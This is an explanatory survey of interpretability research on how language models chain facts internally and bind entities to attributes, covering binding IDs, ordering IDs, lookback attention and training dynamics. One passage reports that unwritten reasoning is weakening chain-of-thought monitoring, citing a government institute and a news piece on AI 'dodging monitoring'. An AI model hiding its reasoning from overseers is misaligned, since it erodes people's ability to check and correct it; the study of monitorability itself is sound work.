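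This works only if the representation of Texas that the model produces internally resembles the one it forms when it reads the word. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the same entity was an ordinary input. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model but −0.003 in the standard model, where the two states had essentially nothing in common.

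They trained looped versions of two designs, one based on GPT-2 and one on Llama, on the made-up facts and on natural-language questions built from Wikidata. The table shows the models' accuracy on new combinations.

| Looped model and data | Both facts chained | Only the first isolated | Only the second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, made-up facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
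| Llama design, made-up facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-2 design, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama design, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The last two columns are the cases where the standard model stayed near chance. Looping fixed much of this failure even though the model never saw isolated facts in chains during training, but the results were still far from perfect when both facts were isolated. Zhang and colleagues used only one extra pass, so their experiments don't show how well looping would work for chains of three or four facts.

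### Chaining steps without writing them down

The models in these experiments are small or, by late 2026, old. The strongest current models can do far more before they write anything. This matters because developers and safety researchers often oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make such oversight possible are weakening.

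The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Problems of this length normally require many intermediate results, so the two-hop gaps measured in 2025 do not indicate what the newest models can do.

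Better training on ordinary text seems to be one cause of stronger unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links such reasoning to lower perplexity after the first stage of training, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It also found that some architecture changes strengthen such reasoning. A LessWrong post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

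If that report is right, Astra can reuse its layers in roughly the way that helped Zhang and colleagues' small models. But looping may not have produced the jump from 6 minutes to 40, since lower perplexity also improves unwritten reasoning. The scores also don't show how Astra combines its steps. To find out, researchers would have to identify an intermediate result in one of these problems, replace it with another value, and check whether the final answer changes to the correct one for that value.

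## Finding out how a language model keeps track of what belongs to what

A model's parameters store the capital of Texas, but the model can hold a new fact from a prompt only in its activations. Suppose a prompt contains one of these two sentences, followed by the question "What does Ann have?"

Ann has the pie, Pete has the jam.

Ann has the jam, Pete has the pie.

Both sentences contain the same words, so adding up the word vectors gives the same total for each. The total would show that a sentence mentions Ann, Pete, a pie and some jam, but not who has what. Binding means representing which value belongs to which name, and researchers call the difficulty of doing this with vectors the binding problem.

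A transformer has a separate vector at each token position, so it does not have to work from a single total. But when it reaches the question about Ann, it still has to get the answer from the position of "pie" rather than "jam". The small network in *Assign and Add* solved this by copying a marker for each variable to the number beside it. Large language models seem to combine several methods.

### Binding IDs

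Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks the items in a pair with a shared binding ID, which is independent of what the items are. In their terms, Ann and Pete are entities, and the pie and the jam are attributes. If *e* and *a* are the entity and attribute in pair number *k*, the activations at their positions are

entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

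attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The first term in each line represents the content, and the second is the binding ID. To answer a question about Ann, the model finds the attribute whose ID matches hers. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) can differ, as long as the model can match them.

If this account is right, exchanging the IDs of the two foods should exchange the model's answers, even though the foods themselves stay where they are:

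| Token | Before | After exchanging the foods' IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | f_E(Ann) + b_E(0) | f_E(Ann) + b_E(0) |
| pie | f_A(pie) + b_A(0) | f_A(pie) + b_A(1) |
| Pete | f_E(Pete) + b_E(1) | f_E(Pete) + b_E(1) |
| jam | f_A(jam) + b_A(1) | f_A(jam) + b_A(0) |

Ann's ID now matches the jam's, so the model should answer "jam". If researchers also swap Ann's and Pete's IDs, Ann's ID matches the pie's again, and the model should answer "pie" again.

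Researchers cannot observe the IDs directly, but exchanging them requires only their difference, b_A(1) − b_A(0). Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples by subtracting the average activation of the first attribute from that of the second. Many different attributes appeared in both places, so their contents cancelled out. Adding the difference to the first attribute's activation and subtracting it from the second's exchanges their IDs.

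They tried this on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, with prompts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model had to name the city where one of them lives. The table shows how often it scored the originally correct city above the other one, after a correction for its bias toward attributes that come later.

| IDs exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
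|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or more, so the reversal depended on the direction of the vectors added. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a variant that changes the ID at the question instead and tests it on names not used to estimate the IDs. A later section covers how networks learn to bind this way during training.

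The model also used the altered bindings in further steps of reasoning. In a harder task, the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on. The model then had to name the favourite colour of someone who lives in the capital of France. Exchanging one set of IDs lowered the accuracy of LLaMA 65B from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both sets restored it to 71–77%.

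The IDs carry over from one kind of sentence to another. In prompts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the IDs with differences estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with differences from sentences about people and fruit, and 71% with those from sentences about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own differences and 33% for guessing. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested.

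They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a model had to connect the letters A and C with the options "Positive" and "Negative". The model bound each letter directly to its option, without a separate ID, and stored the two together at the end of the option's text. Replacing the activations there switched nearly all the answers, although the two prompts had identical tokens at those positions.

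Adding an ID works only because each item has its own token position. If a model added everything into one vector, the total would be the same for "Ann has the pie, Pete has the jam" and "Ann has the jam, Pete has the pie", because both would contain each person, each food and each ID once. Tensor products, which a later section explains, avoid this by multiplying the vectors of paired items instead of adding them.

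### IDs that encode order

With two pairs, a binding ID could be an arbitrary label or could mean "first" or "second". In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found evidence that it encodes order. They used lists of seven items in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, followed by the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". They recorded the activation of the box's letter in that last sentence and looked for the directions along which it varied most.

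In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction followed the order in which the boxes had appeared. Dai and colleagues call the value along this direction an ordering ID. When they moved the activation for Box Z one step along it, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". Two steps gave "map". A step did not always move the answer to the next item in the list. The third step gave "map" again and the fourth gave "string", skipping "coat", because each ordering ID covers a range of values.

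To rule out the possibility that the direction encoded how many tokens came before the box, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, which moves every token further along but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler. This agrees with an earlier test in which Feng and Steinhardt altered the two people's apparent token positions inside the model and saw almost no change in its answers.

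Dai and colleagues then replaced the sentences with ones that did not connect the objects to the boxes, such as a remark that the bell and Box F were scattered around. The model still encoded the order of the items almost as clearly. It therefore assigns ordering IDs to items whether or not they belong together, so two items with the same ID are not necessarily bound. The model can use the IDs to find an answer, but something else has to represent the relation between the items.

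### The lookback mechanism

Dai and colleagues studied only the activations in the question, so they could not show how a model creates ordering IDs or gets from an ID to a word. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama 3 70B. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes.

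They found that the model answers such questions with a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of information, the reference, to two places. One copy, the address, goes to a token that holds something the model may need later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the payload. The pointer forms the head's query, the address forms the key, and the OV circuit moves the payload.

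To answer the question about Carla, the model performs two lookbacks in a row:

| | First lookback | Second lookback |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object | Coffee is the second drink |
| Address, at "coffee" | Second character, second object | Second drink |
| Pointer, at the final token | Second character, second object | Second drink |
| Payload, at "coffee" | Second drink | The word "coffee" |

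The first lookback maps a character and an object to a drink's ordering ID, and the second maps that ID to a word. The model composes the two lookbacks, with the ID "second drink" as the intermediate value.

Prakash and colleagues tested for this value by patching. Their source story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so that Carla fills her cup first, with tea. The right answer to the same question is then "tea", the first drink. They copied the state at the final token from this run into the original run. After layer 56, the patch made the model output "tea" in all 80 cases, because the state already contained the answer. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model output "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories but is the first drink in the original one. At these layers, the state must therefore encode the drink's place in the order rather than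 the drink itself.

Similar experiments located the earlier steps. The ordering IDs of the characters and objects are at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and copies reach the drinks' tokens in layers 33 to 38. Swapping the two drinks' vectors at those layers, along with the addresses and payloads they contain, made the model choose the other drink.

When the story adds that one character can see the other, the model seems to use a third lookback. Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer at layers up to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch alone changed the answer, but patching both places together did. We would expect this from a lookback, because if only the address or only the pointer is replaced, the two no longer match. Prakash and colleagues think that the payload identifies the character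 who is being watched, but they could not confirm this using stories with only two characters.

The layer-by-layer account is based on stories from one template, and only those the model answered correctly, but the researchers also found the mechanism in two other models and in a separate set of stories. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a finding that also fits the use of later attention. When a prompt gave each of two entities its own colours, an entity's own colours were only slightly easier to decode at its token than the other entity's. This advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The model seems to retrieve a binding from where the text stated it instead of carrying it forward.

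### Why order is not enough in a long list

The accounts so far agree that a model leaves marks on items as it reads and matches them when it reaches a question. They also give order the main role, but they come from short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of items and compared three ways in which a model might find the answer:

- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list, such as "second".
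- The lexical mechanism uses the item named in the question. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the model looks for the food that carries a mark of Ann.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

"Positional" here refers to the order of the groups, as with ordering IDs, and not to the number of tokens before them.

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" In "Ann loves pie", the model processes "Ann" before it has seen "pie", so it cannot store information about the pie at "Ann", but it can store a pointer to "Ann" at "pie". When the question mentions pie, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "pie" and uses it to find "Ann".

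All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to design pairs of prompts that separate them. One pair is

Base: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They saved the state at the last token of the source run, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the base run. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

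| What the copied state carries | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| "Second group" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the pie | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the answers that fitted none of the mechanisms came from groups near the predicted one, which suggests that the state encoded position only roughly. Probes supported this, as they could easily identify the first and last groups from the activations but often confused groups in the middle, especially in longer lists.

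This helps explain why the problem did not appear in the earlier studies. A list of two pairs has a first and a last pair but no middle. Binding IDs and ordering IDs accurately describe how a model handles such lists, but they leave out mechanisms that matter more as lists get longer.

In the middle of long lists, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for the model's weak tracking of order. The tasks mostly used groups of three items, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, because the answer's token could carry information about the items before it. It relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, and used both when the answer was in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in all nine models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen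 families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### Testing the pointer to the answer

The experiment with ale, jam and pie leaves a doubt about the reflexive mechanism. If the patched model answers "pie", the copied state may contain either a pointer to the pie or the finished answer. To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source prompt so that its answer, such as "cod", did not occur in the base prompt. The patched model should still answer "cod" if the copied state contains the finished answer, but not if it contains a pointer, because the base prompt has no "cod" to point to.

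Patching at the layer used so far did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. So the model can output a word that is missing from the prompt, and the state at the earlier layer held a pointer.

They also blocked attention between particular tokens. If the model uses the reflexive mechanism, it has to fetch the pointer from the earlier "pie" when it processes "pie" in the question. Blocking attention from the question word to the earlier word and the token after it, in layers 8 to 12, cut accuracy to 6%. For questions that relied on the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90% even when attention from the question word to all the listed items was blocked. This is expected because the model can take the mark of Ann directly from the word "Ann" in the question. The reflexive mechanism therefore needs one more retrieval than the lexical one.

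### Predicting the answers from all three mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula. Suppose a patched state points to group *i*_P by position, group *i*_L by the lexical mechanism and group *i*_R by the reflexive one. The formula gives the item in group *i* the score

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

N is a bell curve centred on *i*_P. Its width σ varies with the place in the list, so it can be narrow at the ends and wide in the middle. Each pair of square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single item, while the positional mechanism raises the scores of the item at *i*_P and its neighbours. The weights w_lex and w_ref also depend on the place in the list.

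The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers about the musicians. They used 8,000 combinations of the three indices, with 150 patched runs for each, and set some combinations aside for testing. The next table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical.

| Version | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
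|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| An exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| The same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predicting from an exact position alone did worse on average than treating all the groups alike, because it puts all the probability on one group, which is often the wrong one. The complete formula did very well, but it predicted probabilities averaged over 150 runs, so it may be less accurate for a single prompt. It also leaves out some of the interaction between the mechanisms. For example, the lexical mechanism had a stronger effect when it pointed to a group near the one the positional mechanism favoured, and a weaker effect when it pointed to a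 group near the one the reflexive mechanism favoured.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found two of the mechanisms inside individual attention heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of nine objects in boxes and examined heads that attended to the right box. Order occupied two or three dimensions of the space in which a head matches queries with keys, while the object's identity usually occupied nine or ten. Swapping either part of the key between two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The two parts did not account for the whole attention score, so the heads also respond to something else.

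### Models that rely less on order

The balance between the mechanisms depends on a model's design. All the models Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their token positions, which gives attention information about distance. Many newer models apply RoPE differently from layer to layer or leave it out of some layers.

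In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same kind of patching test on 22 models. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 standard RoPE models, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common in all nine models with a newer design. Among answers that fitted one of the mechanisms, the percentage that fitted the positional one ranged from 65% in Qwen 2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

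These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in how they handled attention and position. Using RoPE only in layers that attend to the nearest 128 tokens lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting attention in those layers while keeping RoPE everywhere did not lower the ratio. A probe identified an item's place in the list 94.8% of the time in the standard model but only 82.7% of the time in the one with restricted RoPE. It identified the object paired with each box about 99% of the time in both. Restricting RoPE therefore weakened the information about order but not about content. However, even the standard small model used the lexical mechanism most on this task.

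The choice of mechanism may explain some differences in what models do well. Enouen and Galhotra hid four labelled values in a long text and asked models for one of them. The standard model scored 97.0% when the labels shared no words and 84.6% when they shared two of their four words. The model with restricted RoPE scored 88.2% and 57.4%. When asked for every value stored under one label, however, the restricted model scored 80.8% and the standard model 35.0%. Relying on content seems to help a model collect everything relevant but to make similar items harder to distinguish.

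### Beyond short templates

Most of this evidence comes from artificial lists with a fixed wording. Gur-Arieh and colleagues relaxed the format in two ways. Choosing at random among 12 phrasings for each group did not change the results. Adding filler sentences between the groups made little difference at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler the lexical mechanism weakened, and information about order almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The filler mentioned no other people or objects, though, so the text was much simpler than an ordinary document.

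Ordinary texts also say several things about the same person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used passages of several sentences, such as one giving the birthplaces and current homes of Sean and Jose. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, the activations of the cities formed a grid. One direction corresponded to the person a city belonged to, and the other to whether it was the first or second kind of fact. If Sean was born in Phoenix, and Jose was born in Austin but now lives in Berlin, the prompt "like Sean to Phoenix, Jose to" should lead to "Austin". When the researchers moved the activation of "Phoenix" one step in the direction for the kind of fact, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the expected new answer, here "Berlin", rose. An ID therefore needs at least two parts when each person has several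 attributes. The researchers varied the wording of the passages, but still generated them from templates.

A model may also have to represent two bindings at one token. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3 32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read their traits. At the tokens describing one character, the probes could also read the previous character's trait, which the model encoded in directions largely separate from those for the current character's trait. Further tests showed that the model uses the previous character's information to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters have conflicting traits. It does not seem to use this information to answer a direct question such as "What is the tall person's name?", even though a probe can read the answer from it.

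This limit matters for sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where only the last word reveals what Alice prepares and Bob consumes. When a second sentence reversed the roles, with Bob preparing drinks and Alice consuming them, several large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled to say what Bob prepares. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these newer models may have a better way of binding, which might make fuller use of the second copy or not need it.

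## What training leads a network to bind by abstract role

Binding IDs connect particular items in a prompt, such as Ann and the pie. A model can also bind an item to an abstract role, meaning a place in a pattern that any item could fill. In the following prompt, each group of three follows the same rule:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac

ptest ^ yi ^ ptest

ks ^ ixe ^

The right continuation is "ks", because the third item in each group repeats the first, a rule researchers write as ABA. Under the alternative rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second. The items are random tokens, so a model cannot infer the answer from which tokens usually occur together.

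### From tokens to roles and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 70B completes 95% of such prompts correctly after two examples. They describe a mechanism with three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into roles. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the tokens match. It mainly copies where that token stands in its group, not which token it is. The third items of both complete groups, "iac" and "ptest", therefore receive the same mark, for role A. Under ABB, they would receive the mark for role B.
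2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the last "^" attend to the third items of the earlier groups and copy their mark. The model has now predicted that the next item will have role A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads use the mark to find the item with role A in the unfinished group, and copy "ks".

The role is an intermediate value that the first two stages work out from the examples and the third applies to new tokens. The second stage resembles an ordinary induction head, but it continues a sequence of roles instead of a sequence of tokens. Different heads seem to continue roles and tokens, since a head's score on the standard test for induction heads had almost no relation to its effect here (r = 0.11).

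To test each stage, Yang and colleagues needed pairs of prompts that separate roles from tokens. They used the prompt above as the base and patched in activations from the following sources:

| Heads under test | Source prompt | Answer to the source prompt | Where they patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | Third item of each complete group |
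| Symbolic induction | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | Final position |
| Retrieval | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ixe | Final position |

In all three cases, the patch should push the base run from "ks" towards "ixe". In the first two, both prompts have the answer "ks", so patching a head that carries only the answer would change nothing. The patch can favour "ixe" only by replacing role A with role B. In the third, both prompts follow ABA, so the patch has to act through the token itself.

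The predicted effects appeared in early, middle and later layers respectively, each in a small share of the heads. Yang and colleagues measured the change in the gap between the logits of "ixe" and "ks", which shows that a head pushes the answer in the right direction but not how often the answer changes. Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. As they removed the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring ones from the same layers, it fell to zero only after nearly all the model's heads were gone.

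The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two types of head also carry some information about the tokens. But a decoder trained to distinguish ABA from ABB on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the output represents the rule the same way whatever the tokens are.

Yang and colleagues found all three types of head in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Size is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma 2 has about 2 billion. The same three stages appeared in letter-string and word analogies, although the word analogies relied on partly different heads.

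The examples in a prompt seem to activate this mechanism rather than create it. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel detected the three stages in three model families before the models had seen enough examples to answer accurately. Patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% when the prompt contained no examples, and from 17% to 88% when it contained one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, another version of the work, adds that patches of the second stage worked even between prompts that shared no tokens. The mechanism must therefore come from training, and researchers have trained small networks to study how it develops.

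### Shortcuts that form before the general method

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. Each program has 16 assignments and then asks for the value of one variable. A program might contain these lines among others:

b = 8

q = b

z = q

To answer a question about *z*, the network has to trace it through *q* and *b* to 8. Chains had one to four steps, and every program also contained irrelevant assignments, some of which branched off the relevant chain. This network had to repeat the lookup, whereas the one in *Assign and Add* looked up a variable once.

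The network learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, where it stayed until about step 14,000. During this phase, the network relied on two shortcuts, answering with the number on either the first or the second line. These often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of a program. From about step 34,000, the network could trace chains in general, and accuracy eventually passed 99.9%. Five more training runs went through the same phases.

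To see how the trained network finds an answer, Wu and colleagues patched in activations from runs with a different number at the start of the chain. In the example, heads in layers 6 and 7 copy the 8 to the "b" in *q* = *b*. Heads in layers 7 to 9 then copy it to the "q" in *z* = *q* and to the *z* in the question, and heads in layer 11 copy it to the position where the network answers. One head in layer 8 helps with two different steps, so the network partly reuses the same operation along the chain.

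The number and the variable's name occupy different parts of the state. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that carried the number and 26 that carried the name. Swapping only the number directions had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions in 87%. However, the network does not seem to keep a full list of current values. Linear probes at the ends of lines identified at most 31% of the assigned variables' values.

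Wu and colleagues conclude that the general method builds on the early shortcuts instead of replacing them, but their results support this for only one of the two shortcuts. When the answer was on the first line, the number still went almost directly to the final position, and patching it there changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. The shortcut for the second line was active only early in training. The general method takes over when the first line would give the wrong answer, and it does not seem to use the surviving shortcut as a component.

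The surviving shortcut makes the network less reliable on unfamiliar programs. Accuracy stayed high in programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on a later line, but when it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply in programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. The network also did well on longer chains, even with 13 steps, when the answer was on a later line, but got worse when it was on the first line. Ordinary test programs were the same length as the training programs, so they could not reveal this weakness.

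Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason why networks learn to follow variables so late. If *L* is the loss, *s*ⱼ the attention score of token *j* and *A*ⱼ the attention it receives, then

∂L/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ (∂L/∂Aⱼ − Σₖ Aₖ ∂L/∂Aₖ)

The left side determines how strongly training adjusts the score. If a head has learned to attend almost entirely to punctuation, its attention *A*ⱼ to the relevant variable is close to zero. The right side is then also close to zero, so training barely adjusts the score, even when the head is wrong.

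Zhao and Du tested this on a small transformer trained on artificial code. The network learned to follow variables sooner when they either blocked the training signal from punctuation and keywords or deleted these tokens from the code. It learned later when they added noise to the signal from the variables. A head that attends mostly to the first line of a program could get stuck in the same way, but they did not test that kind of shortcut.

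The training data also mattered. In early experiments with shorter chains or fewer irrelevant chains, Wu and colleagues found that networks could solve the task using shortcuts, without learning to bind variables.

### Varying the training data

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) systematically varied the data used to train transformers with the same design as GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained one complete group of three tokens and the first two tokens of a second group, which the model had to complete in the same pattern. The tokens were arbitrary, but using words instead, "dog cup dog pen hat" should continue with "pen", and "dog cup cup pen hat" with "hat".

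To test whether a network represents roles abstractly, they swapped the role at the third token, much as Feng and Steinhardt exchanged binding IDs:

1. Record the activation at the third token in 1,000 ABA prompts and in 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Call the averages e_ABA and e_ABB.
2. Run the network on a new ABA prompt, and change the activation *z* at the third token to z − e_ABA + e_ABB in every layer. For an ABB prompt, do the reverse.
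3. Check whether the network gives the answer that the other rule would require. For "dog cup dog pen hat", it should now answer "hat".

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this happens. The swap can work on new tokens only if the network marks a role in much the same way no matter which token fills it.

The flip rate rose with each kind of diversity that Li and Webb tested:

| What they varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
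|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens that occur in only one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The result for the number of examples is the least surprising, because networks trained on only 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. The second row, which is more informative, shows that accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum at every level, but the flip rate fell sharply as more tokens became tied to one role. If "dog" occurs only as A in training, a network given "dog" in third place can identify the rule as ABA without comparing it with the other tokens.

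A low flip rate does not prove that a network uses such a shortcut. The network might instead compare the tokens at the final position, which the swap does not change directly. Li and Webb therefore also tested networks with the roles reversed, using tokens that had always been A in training as B. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained entirely on tied tokens failed this test. Networks with larger vocabularies passed it, however many of their tokens were tied. A large vocabulary may help because it makes learning each token's role separately harder than learning to compare tokens.

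The table gives flip rates for networks when they first became accurate. Networks with vocabularies of 50 and 100 also reached a high flip rate after much longer training. This late change resembles grokking, although these networks trained without weight decay and already answered new prompts correctly before it.

Network size also affected the order. With a vocabulary of 50, the standard network (86 million parameters) had a flip rate of 0% when it became accurate, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A network with 0.5 million parameters took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that this network was too small to learn the shortcut.

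They found a similar pattern in a task that requires binding IDs, where "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should be followed by "tall". When any token could be a name or a description in training, swapping the IDs changed the answer every time. When each token had only one of these functions, the swap worked 44% of the time. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it worked 23% of the time.

### Which parts of the mechanism need a transformer

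Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might make abstract roles easier to learn. One version had separate MLP parameters for every token position, and another used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. A third, which replaced the usual matching of queries and keys with a small MLP, reached about 90%. Even a network made only of MLP layers reached 100% in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to become accurate, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

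The test was less specific for the network without attention because that network has no separate vector for each token. Li and Webb had to shift its whole internal state at every layer, which could change everything it had computed about the rule, including which token to output. The result shows that the network represents the rule consistently across tokens, but not that it marks the third token with a role. Every prompt also had exactly five tokens, and a network without attention might perform worse if their positions varied.

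The small transformers reproduce only the first stage of the mechanism in Llama. They develop symbol abstraction heads in their first layer, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the state at the final position holds the last two tokens in separate directions, one for role A and one for role B. The middle layers appear to rotate this state by an amount that depends on the rule, so that the correct token lies in the direction that determines the output.

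The evidence for the rotation comes from decoding. Li and Webb trained probes on ABA prompts and tested them on ABB prompts, and vice versa. Probes from the first five layers always identified the token with the same role, while probes from the last five always identified the right answer. No intervention tested the rotation, so it is less certain than the heads. Li and Webb think a network may need a wider range of rules, or more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the other two stages. Their results on diversity therefore better explain how a network learns to recognise roles than how a large model learns to apply them.

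### How training on images changed binding in text

Adding images to the training data can also change how a network binds. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) observed in *Seeing to Generalize* that models trained on both images and text can be better than text-only models at finding information in text. On one such task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0%, while Qwen3-8B, the text model it is based on, scored 62.6%.

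Buzeta and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two lists. The first pairs colours with shapes, such as "red circle, green triangle". The second gives each shape a label, such as "circle: item 1, triangle: item 2". When asked about red, the network should answer "item 1". Networks trained only on text answered perfectly with up to eight objects, the most they had seen in training, but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. The researchers then trained these networks on pictures of the coloured shapes, and finally on text again. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

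Patching, blocked attention and probes showed that the method had changed:

- Before image training, the network used the order of the first list. It found that red came first and, separately, that the circle labelled item 1 also came first. It then chose the label with the matching place, without ever connecting "red" with "circle".
- After image training, it copied the colour to the shape beside it. In one version of the circuit, the circle in the second list then fetched "red" from the circle in the first, and the network chose the label marked "red". In another version, the question about red fetched "circle", and the network used the shape to find the label.

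The second method, which Buzeta and colleagues call symbolic, corresponds to the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described. The network passes on the colour or shape itself, so this method differs from binding by abstract role. A place in the list is a more abstract mark, since it stays the same whatever occupies that place. Marking by place fails on longer lists because the network never learned marks for the ninth place and beyond.

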